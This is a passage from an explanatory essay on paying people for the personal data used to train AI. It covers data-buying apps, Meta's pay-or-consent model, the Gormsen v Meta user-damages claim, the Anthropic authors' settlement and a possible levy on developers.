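The argument is more persuasive for data that companies guard, such as driving records, than for the public web, where developers already copy old forum posts freely. Giving Marta ownership of her post would reduce its use. That might be right for privacy reasons, but the benefit Jones and Tonetti describe comes from data being used more.

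Martens also begins with non-rivalry but is more sceptical of exclusive rights. Data often has two producers, such as a buyer and a seller, and with such rights each could block its use. Data is also often a by-product of something else and costs almost nothing to collect, so nobody needs to be paid to produce it. He would rather make existing rights easier to use, through standard consent notices that software can read and handle on a person's behalf. That could save Marta a lot of clicking, but it helps only where a company has to ask for consent.

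### Apps that pay for data

Several companies have tried to buy data directly from individuals. In 2014 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the start-up Datacoup was offering people $8 a month for access to their social media accounts and payment-card records. Datacoup has since closed. In 2019 TechCrunch revealed that Facebook had been paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that could monitor almost everything they did on their phones. Apple then blocked the app on iPhones.

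A more recent app, Neon, bought data specifically for AI. In 2025 it offered Americans 30 cents a minute to record their phone calls with other Neon users, and sold the recordings to AI companies. It rose quickly in Apple's app rankings. That September, TechCrunch found a security flaw that let users obtain other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and Neon's founder took the service offline.

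An hour of conversation on Neon earned $18, far more than a Reddit user's share of Google's money. Neon was buying conversations that no crawler could copy, but the seller also gave up more. A caller who talks about her sister's divorce sells information about her sister, who receives nothing. Once recordings leak, the seller can't get her privacy back by returning the money. These cases are a small sample, and the failures attracted more press than any successes would have.

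People earn much more by producing new training material. Mercor, which pays experts by the hour to do this, had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025. Commissioning data avoids the problem of inspection, since the data doesn't exist until the buyer has agreed to pay for it, and the buyer can specify its quality. But these people are selling their work, and they may also have to give up privacy to do it. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announces five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, which runs the training platform Outlier.

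### Paying to keep data back

Under a "consent or pay" model, a website charges users for access if they refuse to let it use their data for personalised advertising, rather than paying those who agree. The practice has a basis in the EU Court of Justice's 2023 Meta ruling, where the court said that users who refuse such processing must have an equivalent alternative, if necessary for "an appropriate fee". According to IAPP's *Pay, OK or a third way*, the court did not explain that phrase.

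In November 2023 Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram that choice. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web, and a year later Meta cut it to €5.99, or about €72 a year. Comparing this with the 82 cents from Reddit would exaggerate the gap, because subscribers also get a service without advertisements and Meta has to replace the revenue. Still, people who can't spare €72 have less freedom to refuse, which fits badly with a right meant to belong to everyone equally.

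Regulators objected to the lack of a third option. The EDPB concluded in April 2024 that large platforms would in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offered only payment or tracking. In November 2024 Meta added a free version with less personalised advertisements. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta's original choice had broken the Digital Markets Act and fined the company €200 million. Meta has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, according to *Meta's pay or OK dilemma*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The analysis also describes a court ruling that a site using the pay-or-consent model can't bundle several purposes into a single consent, though the ruling didn't prohibit the model itself.

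Meta changed its screens again in January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) says the new version gives users an "effective choice" between sharing all their data and sharing less of it. BEUC, the European consumer federation, disagrees. Its *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) points out that users must still choose between advertisements and a subscription before they can reach the less personalised version. Those who select it have to sit through advertising breaks, although using less data does not require these breaks. BEUC also says that Meta carries over people's earlier settings, so most users probably start with full personalisation.

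BEUC campaigns for consumers, but its point about the order of the screens is easy to check, and that order is hard to reconcile with a free choice. In March 2026, BEUC asked the Commission to impose further penalties on Meta. European law currently permits charging a fee in principle, but large platforms must offer more than a choice between paying and full tracking.

All of this concerns advertising. A developer that trains without asking for consent has no reason to offer people a discount for giving it.

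Advocate General Medina's opinion on the slogan "Facebook is and remains free" comes closer to treating data as a price. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, she reasoned that data has economic value for the network, and that users can pay with it even though they keep it themselves. The claimants in a British lawsuit argue that this price was too high.

### What would Meta have paid?

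Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition law academic, is suing Meta in an opt-out case on behalf of more than 46 million people who used Facebook in the UK between February 2016 and October 2023. She alleges that Meta abused a dominant market position by making people hand over data about what they did on Instagram and other companies' websites as a condition of using Facebook. She argues that Meta either took too much data in exchange for its service or paid too little for it. Meta denies that it is dominant, that it abused its position and that anybody lost money.

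Her main argument is that in a fair market Meta would have paid for this data. Meta replies that no online platform of its kind has ever paid its users. She therefore added a second argument, based on a type of compensation that English lawyers call user damages. A Scottish judge, Lord Shaw, illustrated the idea in 1914 with a man who takes another's horse from its stable without permission and returns it unharmed. The owner has lost nothing, but the rider still owes him the price of hiring a horse. A court works out that price by imagining what a reasonable buyer and seller would have agreed, even if the real parties would never have made a deal.

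Gormsen's experts propose to calculate the price with the Nash bargaining model. Each side receives at least what it would have had without a deal, and they divide the remaining gain according to their bargaining power. If the data is worth v to Meta, the user's loss of privacy is worth c, and the user gets a share b of the gain, then

price = c + b(v − c)

With invented figures of £20 for v and £4 for c, the gain is £16. If the two sides split it equally, Meta pays £12. If the user gets only a quarter of the gain, Meta pays £8.

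The value of v depends on whether users are assumed to negotiate separately or together. Meta would lose very little if one user refused, so in 46 million separate negotiations v might be close to zero. If all the users negotiated together, Meta could lose everything it earned from this data. Ojukwu and Tweddell (2026) report in *Something for nothing* that Meta argued a hypothetical collective bargain would overstate what individuals would have accepted. The specialist tribunal hearing the case did not regard that as a reason to block the claim, but it will probably have to face the question again if it ever calculates a sum.

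Meta also argued that user damages are never available in competition cases, and appealed when the tribunal disagreed. Three Court of Appeal judges dismissed the appeal on 29 July 2026 in *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen*. They held that the question should be decided at trial and that Gormsen's position was at least strongly arguable. They did not decide whether Meta had broken the law or owed anyone money. The trial should begin in October 2028.

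Fountain Court's *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy* (2026), a note from a London barristers' chambers, values the claim at about £3 billion. That is roughly £65 a person for more than seven years of data, a modest sum, but one that no user would have had a realistic chance of obtaining alone.

A claim like this would not easily transfer to AI training under the GDPR. It depends on competition law, so the developer would have to hold a dominant market position and have abused it. The UK Supreme Court held in a 2021 case against Google that user damages were not available under Britain's earlier data protection statute, because the statute compensated people only for material damage or distress. Article 82 of the GDPR covers more kinds of damage but still requires some damage beyond the infringement itself. Ojukwu and Tweddell think English law is better placed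 than the law of EU member states to award user damages for abuse of dominance, partly because it has a developed theory of such damages and a procedure for awarding them to millions of people.

Lord Leggatt, one of the judges in the Google case, also rejected the idea that privacy and payment are incompatible. He reasoned that if the right to privacy protects a person's choice about who sees their private life, selling access is one way to exercise that right. He wrote that the law "should not be prissy" about compensation when a company takes private information for its commercial value. This answers the objection that payment is undignified well, but it doesn't deal with sellers who later change their minds. Gormsen's claim avoids that problem because it seeks payment for data Meta has already used and doesn't sell Meta any right to use more.

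### Why authors get paid

Copyright has produced much larger payments than data protection. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers some 500,000 titles at about $3,000 each and requires Anthropic to delete the pirated files.

The settlement did not set a price for training, which the judge had already ruled was lawful "fair use" of the books under American law. Keeping a library of pirated copies was not lawful, and the authors had leverage because they could seek damages. For registered works, US courts can award between $750 and $150,000 a book without proof of any loss, so half a million books exposed Anthropic to a potentially ruinous judgment. German users who sue over personal data, by contrast, may each have to show how much harm they suffered.

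The class was also easy to define. The settlement covered books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration, so there was a list of titles and, for most of them, a publisher who knew how to reach the author. There is no comparable list of the people mentioned in scraped web data.

Music shows how payment can work without lawsuits. A songwriter gives a collecting society the right to license her songs. A radio station buys one licence for the society's whole catalogue, and the society distributes the fee according to what the station plays. The station doesn't have to find each songwriter, and no songwriter undercuts the others. GEMA was able to sue OpenAI over song lyrics because it held rights from many songwriters at once. A 2019 EU directive lets member states allow a society to license works by people who never joined, provided those people can opt out.

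The same directive limits authors' copyright by letting developers copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has reserved the rights. Authors therefore have to opt out too. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a developer can override a person's objection by showing compelling reasons, but it can't use the data mining exception to override an author's reservation in this way. It needs another exception or a licence.

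Marta probably owns the copyright in her forum post, since she wrote it. But she has neither registered it nor joined a collecting society, and the forum's terms may let its owner license the text. Reddit's users are in a similar position. Authors get paid through copyright when they have kept control of their rights or have an organisation representing them, and Wührl and colleagues note that publishers have licensed even professional writers' work without asking them.

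### What copying copyright would cost

Personal data lacks most of the features that let authors and songwriters charge for their work. Lawmakers could add these features, but adding some of them would damage the privacy that the GDPR protects.

| What copyright offers | Position under the GDPR | Cost to privacy of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting licences, and in many countries outright sale | A person can withdraw consent at any time | She could not stop a use that she came to regret |
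| A general right to refuse copying, with exceptions | Legitimate interests often makes permission unnecessary | None for her, but search engines and other useful services might need permission from everyone they mention |
| Works with known owners | A post may describe several people and name none of them | Someone would have to connect old usernames with real names |
| Societies that can license a whole catalogue | Each person decides separately | A society might license data about people who object |
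| Fixed damages for registered works in the United States | Claimants must show actual damage | Very little |

The problem in the third row is the most awkward, because a society could pay Marta for her post only by learning that she is nightheron and recording her bank details. At present the developer doesn't know who she is, which protects her. A register detailed enough to pay everyone in a training dataset would itself be highly sensitive.

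Fixed damages would be the easiest feature to borrow. A court could award a standard sum for unlawful training without examining each person's distress, which would also help collective claims pass the German similarity test. But these payments would compensate people for a breach, so developers that trained lawfully would owe nothing.

A levy could also cover lawful training. Many European countries already charge a fee on devices that can copy music and films, and collecting societies distribute the proceeds. A similar charge on AI developers would not require anyone to sell a right, trace an output or reveal a username. If it raised €1 billion a year, each of the EU's 450 million residents could receive about €2.20, so governments might prefer to spend the money on something shared, such as medical research. Marta would benefit whether or not her post was in the dataset, but the levy would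 give her no more say over whether a developer could train on it.
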